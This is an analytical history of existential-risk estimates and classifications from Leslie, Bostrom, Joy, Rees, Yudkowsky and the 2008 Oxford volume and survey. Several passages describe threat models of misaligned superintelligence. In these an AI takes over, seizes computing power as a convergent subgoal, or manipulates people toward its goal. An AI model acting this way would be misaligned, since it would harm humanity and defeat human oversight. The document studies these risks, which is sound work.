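Misaligned AI, the danger that Wiener had described in 1960, gets at most one sentence in the article: "The computers might soon be working towards it themselves." Leslie did not explain why they would. He seems to have listed AI mainly because some of its own researchers looked forward to a world without people, unlike the geneticists who had warned about their own work in 1974. Three years later, *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) summarised the threats, and the only one involving computers was that they might replace humans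 entirely.

### The doomsday argument

Throughout the book, Leslie uses the doomsday argument, a probabilistic argument that people should think early extinction more likely than the hazards alone suggest because of when they are alive. The cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s but did not publish it. According to Milan Ćirković's *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, Leslie was the first to publish it, in 1989. The astrophysicist Richard Gott arrived at a version independently.

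It relies on Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. A hypothesis gains support to the extent that it made the evidence more likely than its rivals did. Reilly gives an example from the book. You have entered a lottery and are 98 per cent sure that it has 1,000 tickets, but you allow a 2 per cent chance that it has only 10. Your ticket then comes out among the first three drawn. To revise your view, multiply each starting probability by the chance of such an early draw:

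- 10 tickets: 0.02 × 3/10 = 0.006
- 1,000 tickets: 0.98 × 3/1,000 = 0.00294

The first figure is 67 per cent of the total, so the small lottery has gone from very unlikely to probable.

Leslie treated a person's place in the order of human births as the number of the draw. He estimated that about one in ten of all humans born so far are alive now. If humanity died out soon, living today would be fairly ordinary. But if it survived many more centuries at its present size, perhaps only one human in 10,000 would have lived when we do. Our position is then a thousand times more probable if extinction comes early.

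The argument can only revise an estimate that someone has already reached by looking at the hazards. It gives no reason to fear one hazard more than another, such as AI more than germ warfare.

### 5, 30 or 40 per cent

Leslie first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5 per cent, which he called a "guesstimate". With his thousandfold ratio, Bayes's theorem would raise that to about 98 per cent, but he raised it only to 40 per cent in the newspaper article of February 1996 and to 30 per cent in the book, published the next month. Times Higher Education quotes the book's estimate that the chance of surviving the five centuries is "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", and Smith reports that Leslie confirmed the move from 5 to 30 per cent in private correspondence. Since the two higher figures appeared only a month apart, he probably held neither firmly.

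Smith also reports that the figure was not higher because Leslie thought the universe might be indeterministic to a significant extent, meaning that the past does not fix the future. The number of tickets in a lottery is settled before the draw, but if the future is open, the number of humans who will ever live may not be settled yet, which weakens the comparison. No formula converts that doubt into 30 per cent, and Leslie seems to have chosen the figure by judgement. Bayes's theorem would give a rise from 5 to 30 per cent if our position were about eight times likelier under early extinction, and a rise to 40 per cent if it were about 13 times likelier.

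Bracewell objected that after so much technical discussion, Leslie merely reported what he felt "inclined to say". He thought Leslie should have combined the separate risks into one figure, as an actuary can with risks of death. But actuaries have mortality tables, and no equivalent exists for risks like grey goo.

Later writers mostly repeated the book's number. *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a widely read warning by Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy, put Leslie's estimate at "at least 30 percent". This fits the book's wording about survival but leaves out its time limit of five centuries. Bostrom kept the time limit in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and added that such estimates may be alarming partly because people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

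Leslie (2010), in *The risk that humans will soon be extinct*, was hopeful about humanity's future if it lasted a little longer, because he thought it would then probably start to spread across the galaxy. Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, connects him with Sagan and the philosopher Derek Parfit, who also thought the next few centuries would be the most dangerous.

### Objections and Leslie's replies

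A common objection is that an ancient Roman could have used the same reasoning to predict an early end to humanity, and would have been wrong. Reilly reports Leslie's answer that the Roman's position was unusual and that the population explosion has since changed the odds. This answer is reasonable as far as it goes, because good probabilistic reasoning can mislead a few people in unusual positions.

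Mark Greenberg made a deeper objection in *Apocalypse Not Just Now* (London Review of Books, 1999). Suppose an urn holds either 10 or 100 numbered balls and you draw number 3. That is evidence for 10 balls, but only if every ball was equally likely to be drawn and ball 3 would have been in the urn either way. Greenberg argued that people do not meet both conditions. Nobody picked you at random from all past and future humans, and whoever considers the argument must be alive at the time. If you assume that you could have been born at any point in history, you might have been one of the later people, who would never exist if humanity died out early, so your existence would be less likely under early extinction.

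That last point can cancel the argument exactly. Ken Olum's *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* compares a short future in which about 200 billion humans ever live with a long one of 200 trillion. Finding yourself this early is a thousand times likelier in the short future. But if a larger population makes it likelier that you exist, a premise philosophers call the self-indication assumption, then existing is a thousand times likelier in the long one. The two factors cancel, so a 5 per cent estimate for the short future stays at 5 per cent.

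Leslie rejected as absurd the idea that a person's chance of being born rises with the number of people who will ever live. He thought the only relevant question was how likely you are to find yourself in the twentieth century, given that you were born. When Greenberg challenged him in a public exchange, Leslie said that we need to consider only the actual course of history, in which you certainly exist, and that a vast future population would still make you exceptionally early. Greenberg answered that this assumes what Leslie had to prove, because if you could not have been born at any other time, your being early is no evidence about how many people will come after you.

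Greenberg's case seems stronger, but the self-indication assumption also has an awkward consequence. It makes merely being alive strong evidence for whichever theory predicts the most people, however strong the other evidence against it. Philosophers still disagree about the doomsday argument. Antony Flew thought it "manifestly valid", according to Smith, while Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, blamed it on faulty statistical inference and listed 15 earlier discussions, three of them by Leslie himself. Anyone who rejects the argument is left with Leslie's list of hazards and his first guess of 5 per cent.

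## Nick Bostrom's classification of 2002

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Yale, built on Leslie's list and gave the subject much of its vocabulary in a 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. He called Leslie's book excellent but thought it a mistake to apply the doomsday argument to humanity's actual situation. Leslie had grouped hazards mostly by their source, while Bostrom grouped them by what humanity would lose, which made room for outcomes in which people or their successors survive.

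Bostrom sorted risks by scope and intensity and reserved the word "existential" for those that are both global and terminal. He gave four reasons for treating these risks separately. Nobody can learn from an existential disaster by trial and error. The institutions and habits that people developed for epidemics and accidents may not suit a kind of disaster that nobody has seen. Protection against extinction is a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid, so markets will probably supply too little of it. Finally, anyone who cares about future generations has to count the loss of those generations as part of the harm.

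### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom took the names of his four categories from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending with a whimper and from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman. Three of the four definitions depend on "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.

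| Category | What happens | Entries, apart from "something unforeseen" |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Ten, given below |
| Crunch | Humans live on but can never become posthuman | Exhausted resources or a ruined environment; a world government or other fixed social order that stops progress; "dysgenic" pressures; technology that proves too difficult |
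| Shriek | A posthuman society arises, but it is a narrow sliver of what was possible and desirable | Takeover by an uploaded mind; flawed superintelligence; a repressive world regime |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises and slowly loses almost everything we value | Evolution that erodes our values; conquest by extraterrestrials |

Bostrom thought a crunch much less likely than a bang. The "dysgenic" entry is an old eugenic worry that less intelligent people will have more children until civilisation can no longer sustain itself. He included it but gave two reasons to doubt it, that IQ scores had risen throughout the twentieth century and that human genes change too slowly to matter before other developments overtake them.

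### The eleven bangs

Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. He meant the order more as a basis for discussion than as a firm claim.

1. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology
2. Nuclear holocaust
3. The shutdown of a computer simulation in which we are living
4. Badly programmed superintelligence
5. A genetically engineered biological agent
6. Accidental misuse of nanotechnology ("grey goo")
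7. Something unforeseen
8. Physics disasters
9. Naturally occurring disease
10. Asteroid or comet impact
11. Runaway global warming

The first entry concerns the deliberate misuse of self-copying robots the size of bacteria, which could eat the living world, poison it or block out its sunlight. Bostrom expected such a robot to be easier to build than a worldwide defence against it. Governments would find the work hard to spot because it needs no rare isotopes or large factory. He also feared an arms race in which each state would gain by striking first. He ranked accidents sixth because careful engineers could make the robots depend on a chemical not found in nature, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working.

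Bostrom counted nuclear war as an existential risk because nobody could be sure it wouldn't kill everyone, given the uncertainty about nuclear winter and the chance of larger arsenals in future. The world had about two thousand tons of plutonium, roughly ten times the amount in existing warheads.

The fifth entry had the most recent evidence. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of vaccinated ones. They quickly published the work in the open scientific literature. Bostrom put warming last because he hoped technology could counteract it before it became truly dangerous. His scenario was a self-reinforcing greenhouse effect, like the one that may have happened on Venus, and was much more extreme than the warming climate scientists usually discuss.

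Apart from nuclear war, nobody had yet seen any of the top six risks happen, and most depended on technology that nobody could yet build. Bostrom ranked them highly because humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years and has no such record with new technology. But the top entries also have the least evidence to rank them by. The first now looks misplaced, because nobody has built a self-copying nanorobot, while genetic engineering and AI have advanced a long way.

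### AI among the shrieks and whimpers

AI ranks fourth among the bangs, but all three named shrieks can also involve it. In the first, scientists copy a person's mind onto a computer before anyone has built a human-level AI. The copy makes itself more intelligent, uses that intelligence to improve itself again, and becomes powerful enough to stop anyone else from doing the same. In the second, flawed superintelligence, an AI with faulty goals takes over and imposes them on the posthuman world.

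In the third, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals and sets up a repressive world government. Bostrom added that if such a machine arose suddenly, the future might reflect only the peculiar values of its owners or designers. The danger is that other people get no say, even though the AI does exactly what its makers want and so is not misaligned in the usual sense. Bostrom judged the shrieks as a group to have substantial probability.

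AI is also a main cause of the first whimper. Uploaded minds and AIs could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than people do. Competition would favour those that put no resources into unproductive "hobbies", and the winners might not play, or even be conscious. Bostrom thought the only protection might be a single highest authority able to shape the competition, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

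Bostrom gave very little weight to the scenario familiar from films, in which humans fight a conventional war against robots of roughly human ability. He warned of a "good-story bias", the tendency to find a disaster plausible if it would make a good plot, which sudden extinction would not.

Bostrom also saw AI as a possible remedy. He argued for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, and he named superintelligence as especially worth promoting. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period in which the world had dangerous nanorobots but no defence against them. Developing nanotechnology first, by contrast, would do little to make AI safer. His argument depends on the superintelligence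 being well programmed, and he listed a badly programmed one as his fourth bang.

### What qualified, and how likely it all was

Bostrom counted a hazard if, on present knowledge, it had a real subjective probability of causing a global and terminal disaster. Each of his categories includes a catch-all entry for things that nobody has foreseen. Among the bangs, he ranked the unforeseen above asteroids, disease and global warming.

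Bostrom left out hazards he considered too unlikely to be terminal, including supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares, supernovae, loss of biodiversity, air pollution, a gradual fall in human fertility and religious doomsday scenarios. Leslie had listed several of these and had also treated Schopenhauer's pessimism as a threat. Bostrom replied that if it really were better not to exist, extinction would not be a disaster. Mass suicide in the mistaken belief that Schopenhauer was right would count as an existential disaster, but he thought it extremely improbable.

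The physics entry seems to break the rule. Bostrom wrote that the accelerator disasters seem impossible according to the best current theories, yet he ranked them above asteroids. His justification was that physicists run such experiments because they do not know what will happen, so the theories might be wrong. He set out the general argument in a paper eleven years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If A is an analysis that makes a catastrophe X look very unlikely, then

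P(X) = P(X | A is sound) × P(A is sound) + P(X | A is flawed) × P(A is flawed).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an analysis puts the odds of disaster at one in a billion if its reasoning is sound, but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious mistake. If the odds of disaster given such a mistake are one in a thousand, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the original estimate and nearly all of the total.

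The same reasoning could put supervolcanoes back on the list, since geologists make mistakes too. Bostrom could answer that supervolcanoes have erupted many times without wiping us out. But he warned against trusting this record too far, because people can only find themselves on a planet that escaped, even if it escaped by luck. Which hazards he listed therefore depends a good deal on his judgement.

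Bostrom wrote that putting the total probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He attached no date to the figure, although he discusses the next century or two in nearby passages. Leslie's estimate of 30 per cent covered five centuries and relied partly on the doomsday argument, which Bostrom did not use.

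Bostrom described two ways to estimate the chance that humanity avoids existential disaster. The direct way is to give each disaster a probability and subtract the sum from one. He ranked the disasters but gave them no probabilities, so he did not carry this out. The indirect way is to reason from general facts about the world. For example, we see no sign of alien civilisations, so at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space must be very improbable. If that step lies ahead of us, our prospects are bad. Bostrom conceded that it could equally lie in the distant past, and that little follows from the argument on its own. He relied more on his simulation argument. He argued that people who believe they are not living in a simulation, as most do, must accept either that humanity will almost certainly never become posthuman or that posthuman civilisations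 almost never run large numbers of simulations of their ancestors.

Bostrom did not explain how these considerations add up to 25 per cent or more. His practical advice does not depend on that figure, because he said that even a chance of about 1 per cent would deserve very serious attention given how much is at stake. In 2013 he reported that people who had examined the question typically put the risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent.

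### Where the AI entry came from

On superintelligence, Bostrom cited his own earlier work and that of Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson and the young AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Most of these writers were transhumanists or popular with transhumanists. Bostrom was a transhumanist himself and had helped write *The Transhumanist FAQ* in 1999. His 2002 paper cites neither Wiener's warning of 1960 nor Good's 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion.

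Nanotechnology may also come first because of where Bostrom tried out the paper. In April 2001 he presented an early version in Palo Alto at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, which the engineer Eric Drexler had founded to prepare society for nanotechnology. Many of the paper's sources on nanotechnology are by Drexler or come from the institute's own publications and conferences. These writers knew the subject well, but they were also especially inclined to believe that the technology was coming.

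The example of the AI that turns the solar system into a calculating device probably came from Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he had co-founded in 2000. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described a "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", in which someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis, a famous problem that was then unsolved, with the same fatal result. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom attributed the disaster to someone mistaking a subgoal for a "supergoal", and he cited an earlier draft of Yudkowsky's text. The idea possibly began earlier, with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, according to *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong.

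In Yudkowsky's terms, a supergoal is what an agent ultimately wants and a subgoal is a step towards it. A person who wants a proof wants it for some further reason, and not badly enough to kill six billion people. An AI whose only supergoal is the proof lacks that context, so it would have a reason to seize more computing power even for a tiny benefit, because it would have no other goal to weigh against doing so. Yudkowsky noted that turning the solar system into computers would serve a great many different supergoals, and he called such a step a "convergent subgoal".

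Yudkowsky, however, was much less worried about this particular mistake than Bostrom's paper suggests. He wrote that giving an AI such a supergoal would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", and that if errors of this general kind were a serious problem, researchers would first see many harmless ones in the laboratory. Marlow (2001), in *Re: Singurapture*, a message to the transhumanist Extropians mailing list, quotes his complaint, made in the same month as Bostrom's talk, that the catastrophe was "not a plausible failure" for the kinds of AI he was proposing. Yudkowsky still thought unfriendly AI in general was an existential risk, and to show how serious it was, he cited Bostrom's list, on which it came "number four out of eleven".

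Bostrom and Yudkowsky were citing each other in 2001, so their agreement counts as roughly one opinion. They also agreed about remedies. Yudkowsky argued that safe AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI, so people should tackle AI first.

### Bill Joy's three technologies

Bostrom also discussed his paper with Bill Joy, whose April 2000 essay in Wired had brought similar fears to a much larger audience. Joy had designed widely used software and microprocessors, and he had always regarded thinking robots as science fiction. In 1998 he heard Kurzweil argue in a hotel bar that they were possible in the near term, and he then read Moravec's forecast that robots would succeed us. Like Leslie, he was alarmed by the optimism of people who expected such things.

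Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, he wrote, "but one bot can become many". He also argued that individuals or small groups could misuse these technologies with knowledge alone, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information. The Register (2000), which called the essay landmark and scary, complained that sensationalists had seized on a passage Joy quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". Kaczynski argued in the passage that people might drift into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide.

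Three of Bostrom's bangs, the two nanotechnology entries and the engineered virus, fit Joy's scheme exactly. The AI entry fits less well. Joy pictured a robot species that makes evolved copies of itself and outcompetes us, while Bostrom's calculating device does not need to reproduce and does its damage because someone gave it the wrong goal. Joy also did not count nuclear war as a new danger, since he was writing about the dangers the twenty-first century would add to it.

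They differed most on what to do. Joy wanted "relinquishment", in which humanity would give up certain lines of research. His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the international convention that followed in 1972. He admitted that checking compliance would be harder for technologies with large commercial markets. He rejected Drexler's proposed shield against nanorobots because the shield might itself attack living things.

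Yudkowsky answered that "we" could not relinquish anything, because humanity does not act as one. He argued that as computing power grew cheaper, uncooperative states would be able to build AI, then small factions, and eventually a lone hacker. He said that anyone who thought a worldwide ban feasible should first try one on nuclear weapons. Bostrom also doubted that a ban could be completely effective and preferred to build the defences first. He went further than either of them in arguing that if a country refused to regulate nanotechnology when a single release could destroy the biosphere, other states should be ready to use force against it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, which gives the sceptics some support. But several countries did give up such weapons, so Joy's example still has some value.

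### The objection to posthuman potential

Bostrom's classification assumes a view of what the future is for. Under his definition of a crunch, a peaceful and prosperous civilisation that could never move beyond ordinary human bodies and lifespans would be an existential disaster, however long it lasted. Someone who thinks ordinary human life is good enough, or that enhancement would spoil it, would call the same future a success. The risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp later criticised the field on related grounds.

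The contested value placed on posthumanity changes what goes on the list. A religious or ecological movement that permanently stopped technological progress appears as a hazard, alongside exhausted resources. Bostrom noted that if a desirable future must include many of the people now alive, then even reaching posthumanity smoothly in eighty years would be a shriek unless people found a way to live longer or to preserve the dead. He left open whether to accept that premise. The bangs depend less on the value of posthumanity, because a person can fear extinction without any opinion about posthumans.

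In 2013 he dropped the word "posthumanity" from the definitions. Its replacement was "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. The four new classes were:

- human extinction before technological maturity
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches it
- flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches it in a way that wastes most of the possible value
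- subsequent ruination, in which things go well at first and later developments destroy the prospects for good

One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation is a world in which machines replace people but have no conscious experience, the outcome Leslie had feared. Bostrom names biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence as sources of significant risk, but does not give a ranked list of hazards. He also warns that new research money might go to minor dangers that are easier to study.

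The revision makes the value judgements easier to see but does not remove them. Bostrom wrote that the first two classes are purely descriptive, because an observer could in principle check whether humanity had died out or stagnated. He conceded that the other two require value judgements, which makes existential risk "in part an evaluative notion", like democracy. Yet calling stagnation a catastrophe is also a value judgement. Bostrom defended it by pointing to what mature technology could produce, including astronomical numbers of long and happy lives. This will not persuade people who do not think that creating more happy people makes the world better.

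Bostrom calculated that if a billion people can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives about a century, the future holds 10^16 lives, twenty times Sagan's estimate. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 10^8 lives in expectation. If minds can also run on computers throughout the accessible universe, the total rises to 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He acknowledged that moral theories that rely on such calculations have unresolved problems with tiny probabilities and infinite values.

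He also argued that people need not accept such calculations to care about extinction. The philosopher Robert Adams thought that we owe loyalty to the human future as a shared project, which extinction would end. Extinction would also frustrate many people's strongest wishes and break faith with the ancestors who passed civilisation on to us. Many religious believers would condemn people who destroyed God's creation. And if killing some of humanity is wrong, killing all of it is at least as wrong. Views still differ on how much priority these reasons give to preventing extinction. Bostrom cited the philosopher James Lenman, who has argued that it largely does not matter when humanity dies out, provided that it is not too soon.

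This defence is strong for extinction, particularly a violent extinction in the near future, which would be terrible for the people alive at the time. It is weaker for stagnation, because ancestors, religious duties and the wrongness of killing give people little reason to regret a contented society that stops inventing things. Adams's project includes an endless search for scientific knowledge, so it gives Bostrom some support there.

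His other answer was that we may be badly confused about what is valuable, and should therefore keep our options open until we understand it better. That is a reason to avoid any irreversible change, including a permanent ban on technology. But he wanted humanity to become far more intelligent and technologically powerful before choosing, so a person who objects to becoming posthuman would have to accept much of the change before the discussion began.

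## The Oxford volume and expert survey of 2008

### Two books for general readers

Bostrom's 2002 paper appeared in a specialist journal, but two better-known people soon wrote about the same subject for the general public. The cosmologist Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. He recalled in the New Statesman (2014) that he had put a question mark after the title, but his publisher deleted it, and the American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*.

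Rees covered nuclear war and asteroids but concentrated on newer dangers. *End of the world?*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, names engineered pathogens, runaway nanomachines and superintelligent computers as his main subjects. A Reuters story, summarised in Bible Study Tools' *Fear, Apocalypse*, lists his biggest threats as nuclear terrorism, engineered viruses, "rogue machines" and genetic engineering that alters human character. Rees seems to have chosen these mainly because one malicious person or an innocent mistake could bring about any of them.

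Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, reports that Rees also bet $1,000 that a biological attack or accident would kill a million people by 2020. Covid-19 had killed more than that by the end of 2020, but nobody has settled whether it began with a laboratory accident.

Rees's best-known figure is a 50 per cent chance of disaster this century, up from 20 per cent a hundred years earlier. Bostrom (2009) listed it among estimates of existential risk, as the odds that "we shall survive" the century. But Rees wrote in 2014 that he had not thought humanity would wipe itself out, only that it would be lucky to avoid "devastating setbacks". His figure is therefore closer to an estimate of global catastrophe, and is not comparable with Leslie's 30 per cent for extinction.

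Richard Posner, a judge on the US Court of Appeals, mainly asked whether governments were doing enough about unlikely disasters. In *Catastrophe*, Posner (2004) analysed AI alongside global warming and bioterrorism, but did not dwell on it. Peter (2005), reviewing the book on the Bayesian Investor Blog, found its summary of the risks thorough but was disappointed that AI got so little attention. Bostrom noted that Posner called the risk of extinction significant without giving a number.

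### An institute at Oxford

The next catalogue had the backing of an institution, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford when he learned that the IT entrepreneur James Martin planned to fund research there on the future. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom made his case to the university's development office and, according to institute legend, sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for the institute, which Bostrom directed until it closed in 2024.

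The institute's first major project was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its first researchers. Money was short, and members sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. They had discussed the dangers of AI for years, but AI became a major focus only around 2010.

Bostrom and Ćirković conceived the book in 2004, before the institute existed, while Ćirković was visiting Oxford. They thanked Leslie for stimulating their interest in extreme risk many years earlier.

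### What counted as a global catastrophe

Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used a looser test than Bostrom had in 2002. A disaster that killed ten million people or caused ten trillion dollars of damage would count, even if some part of the world escaped. One that killed 10,000 people or caused ten billion dollars of damage would be too small. They deliberately left the cases in between undefined, such as a disaster that killed a million people.

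By this test, global catastrophes have happened many times. The volume's examples, none of which was existential, include the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

The test also covers things that people do not usually call catastrophes. Infectious disease was killing about 15 million people a year, and the editors conceded that one could call this an ongoing catastrophe rather than a risk. They estimated that ageing caused perhaps two-thirds of the world's 57 million annual deaths, and wrote that it would top any list of risks if it were only probable instead of certain.

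After a general section on method, the book has thirteen chapters on hazards, in three groups.

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Nature | Supervolcanoes; comets and asteroids; supernovae, gamma-ray bursts, solar flares and cosmic rays |
| Unintended consequences | Climate change; pandemics; AI; physics experiments; social collapse |
| Hostile acts | Nuclear war; nuclear terrorism; biotechnology; nanotechnology; totalitarianism |

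The looser test let in supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, which Bostrom had left out in 2002. The volcano chapter covers the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 75,000 years ago. According to one theory, it cooled the climate so severely that only about 4,000 people survived.

But the editors did not apply the test strictly. Arnon Dar, who wrote the chapter on radiation from space, judged those dangers very small, and the physicist Frank Wilczek thought an accelerator disaster extremely unlikely. Bostrom and Ćirković kept such chapters because it is useful to learn that a risk is small and how someone worked that out. They also argued that covering only the hazards scientists can measure would leave out many of the largest ones. They admitted that the book should have had a chapter on large-scale conventional war. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for *Risk Analysis*, thought the loss of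 biodiversity was the most glaring omission.

In practice the editors seem to have included whatever serious people had proposed as a global danger, provided that someone could write about it. They also took subjective risk seriously, writing that if you don't know whether there is a lion in a cave, it can be sensible to stay out even if the cave is in fact empty.

Posner's chapter judges spending on a hazard whose probability nobody can estimate by dividing what the world spends each year on preventing the disaster by the damage it would do. Spending a million dollars a year against a billion dollars of damage suggests that people are acting as if the annual chance were one in a thousand. NASA was spending about four million dollars a year on the search for large asteroids, which implies an annual chance of one in 2.5 million if the damage is ten trillion dollars, the editors' minimum. If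 the true chance looks higher than the implied one, spending may be too low, though not if the useful precautions are cheap and someone has already paid for them. For a hazard on which nobody spends anything, the method implies a probability of zero, which shows only that people have ignored it.

### Where AI stood in the book

Bostrom and Ćirković wrote that they used the three groups "for convenience only". An earthquake is natural, for example, but the number of deaths depends on where and how people build. The editors put pandemics under unintended consequences and, like ÓhÉigeartaigh later, did not class them as natural.

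Putting AI in the same group classed it as a kind of accident. That fits a machine that pursues the wrong goal, but not Bostrom's third shriek, in which a few people use the machine to rule everyone else. The book placed nanotechnology under hostile acts, although its chapter on the subject also covers accidents with self-copying robots. A reader guided by the groups would expect accidental harm from AI and deliberate harm from nanotechnology, although either could cause both.

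Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI and another on the mental biases that distort judgements about large risks. At 38 pages, the AI chapter is the longest on any hazard except nuclear terrorism, although the editors warned readers not to treat length as a measure of importance. Much of it is about misunderstandings of AI. Yudkowsky wrote that AI researchers had a reputation for breaking promises, whereas astronomers have no such reputation, even though building a star is also very hard. He concluded that people easily believe they understand intelligence when they do not. He added that few people would press a button they knew would destroy the world, but someone might press it believing it did something else.

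Yudkowsky then argued that superintelligence could arrive very suddenly. This claim is about speed, so someone who believes human-level AI is a century away can still expect it to become vastly more capable soon after it arrives. He described a superintelligence as a very powerful optimisation process that "hits small targets in large search spaces". It finds the few actions that achieve its goal among an enormous number of possible ones, and it may manipulate people to achieve that goal.

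He thought the makers of a superintelligence could fail in two ways. In a philosophical failure, they give it a goal that sounds good but is misguided or morally worthless. In a technical failure, they have a good goal in mind but build a system that pursues something else. He considered both very serious existential risks, and concluded that people must learn how to make a superintelligence friendly before they learn how to make one at all. He seems to have become more worried about mistakes since 2001, when he thought one well-known error of this kind was too stupid to be plausible.

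The editors were more cautious, writing that AI was neither an ongoing nor an imminent danger and that people disagreed more about its seriousness than about that of pandemics. In the long term, though, they thought it was arguably the main challenge facing humanity. They expected nuclear war, the misuse of biotechnology and social collapse to be substantial risks within a decade or so, and AI, nanotechnology and totalitarianism to matter more later. Rees, who wrote the foreword, gave AI only three sentences, although superintelligent computers had been a main subject of his own book. He borrowed Good's phrase about the last invention and advised readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar".

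### Who wrote it

Bostrom and Ćirković explained how they chose the topics but not how they chose the authors. The volume had 25 authors, including the two editors. Many were established specialists, such as Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, and Yacov Haimes, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis. Others already had ties to Bostrom. Robin Hanson, who wrote on social collapse, and Peter Taylor, who wrote on insurance, were research associates of the institute, and Bostrom had cited Hanson and Yudkowsky on superintelligence in 2002.

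The editors could choose from established fields of scientists for asteroids or influenza, but AI risk had no such field. They turned to someone who had argued for years that the danger was real, and they did not pair him with a mainstream AI researcher. Baum was nonetheless glad that they had included AI and nanotechnology, which lacked strong institutional support for research. His chapter appeared alongside chapters on nuclear war and climate change in a book from Oxford University Press.

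### The survey

Two weeks after publication, from 17 to 20 July 2008, the institute held a conference on the same subject at Oxford's Saïd Business School. One aim was to bring together some of the book's authors, according to *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008), a note from IEET, a think tank to which both editors belonged. The organisers also used a questionnaire to ask participants for their best guess at the chance of eight kinds of disaster before 2100, each at three levels of severity, and at the overall chance of human extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

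| Disaster before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Worst engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Worst nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Worst natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
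| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

The AI row stands out because its medians for a billion deaths and for extinction are the same. The median for nuclear war falls from 10 per cent for a billion deaths to 1 per cent for extinction, and for a natural pandemic it falls from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone. The editors had said much the same of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which humanity is either completely safe or doomed. The comparison is rough, since the median in each column may come from a different respondent.

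The median extinction estimates for the individual risks add up to about 17.6 per cent, slightly below the overall median of 19 per cent. That sum counts nuclear war twice, once alone and once among all wars. Medians don't have to add up to the overall figure, but the small gap suggests that respondents assigned little probability to dangers not on the questionnaire.

### What the survey cannot show

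Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They called the survey informal and plotted the individual answers on a chart, but did not say how many people answered. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophe, so they probably worried about it more than most people do. Many of them studied hazards other than AI, so the 5 per cent estimate for AI is largely a guess by people from other fields.

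The report also left missing answers out of the medians, though it acknowledged that some blanks might have meant "zero". Suppose nine people give answers of 1 to 9 per cent, one for each whole number, and four others leave the question blank. The median of the nine answers is 5 per cent, but if all four blanks meant zero, it drops to 3. Readers cannot tell from the published report how large the effect was, or whether it was larger for AI than for war.

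"Global Catastrophic Risks Survey" also warned about two biases. People tend to give a danger a higher total probability when asked about each of its parts separately, which is called unpacking bias. They also judge an event more likely when they can easily think of examples, as the respondents probably could after several days of lectures on disasters.

Another problem is that the AI question combines the chance that anyone will build a superintelligence by 2100 with the chance that it will then kill everyone. A respondent who thought superintelligence very likely but fairly safe could give the same 5 per cent as one who thought it unlikely but nearly always fatal, though the two would disagree about most of what matters for policy.

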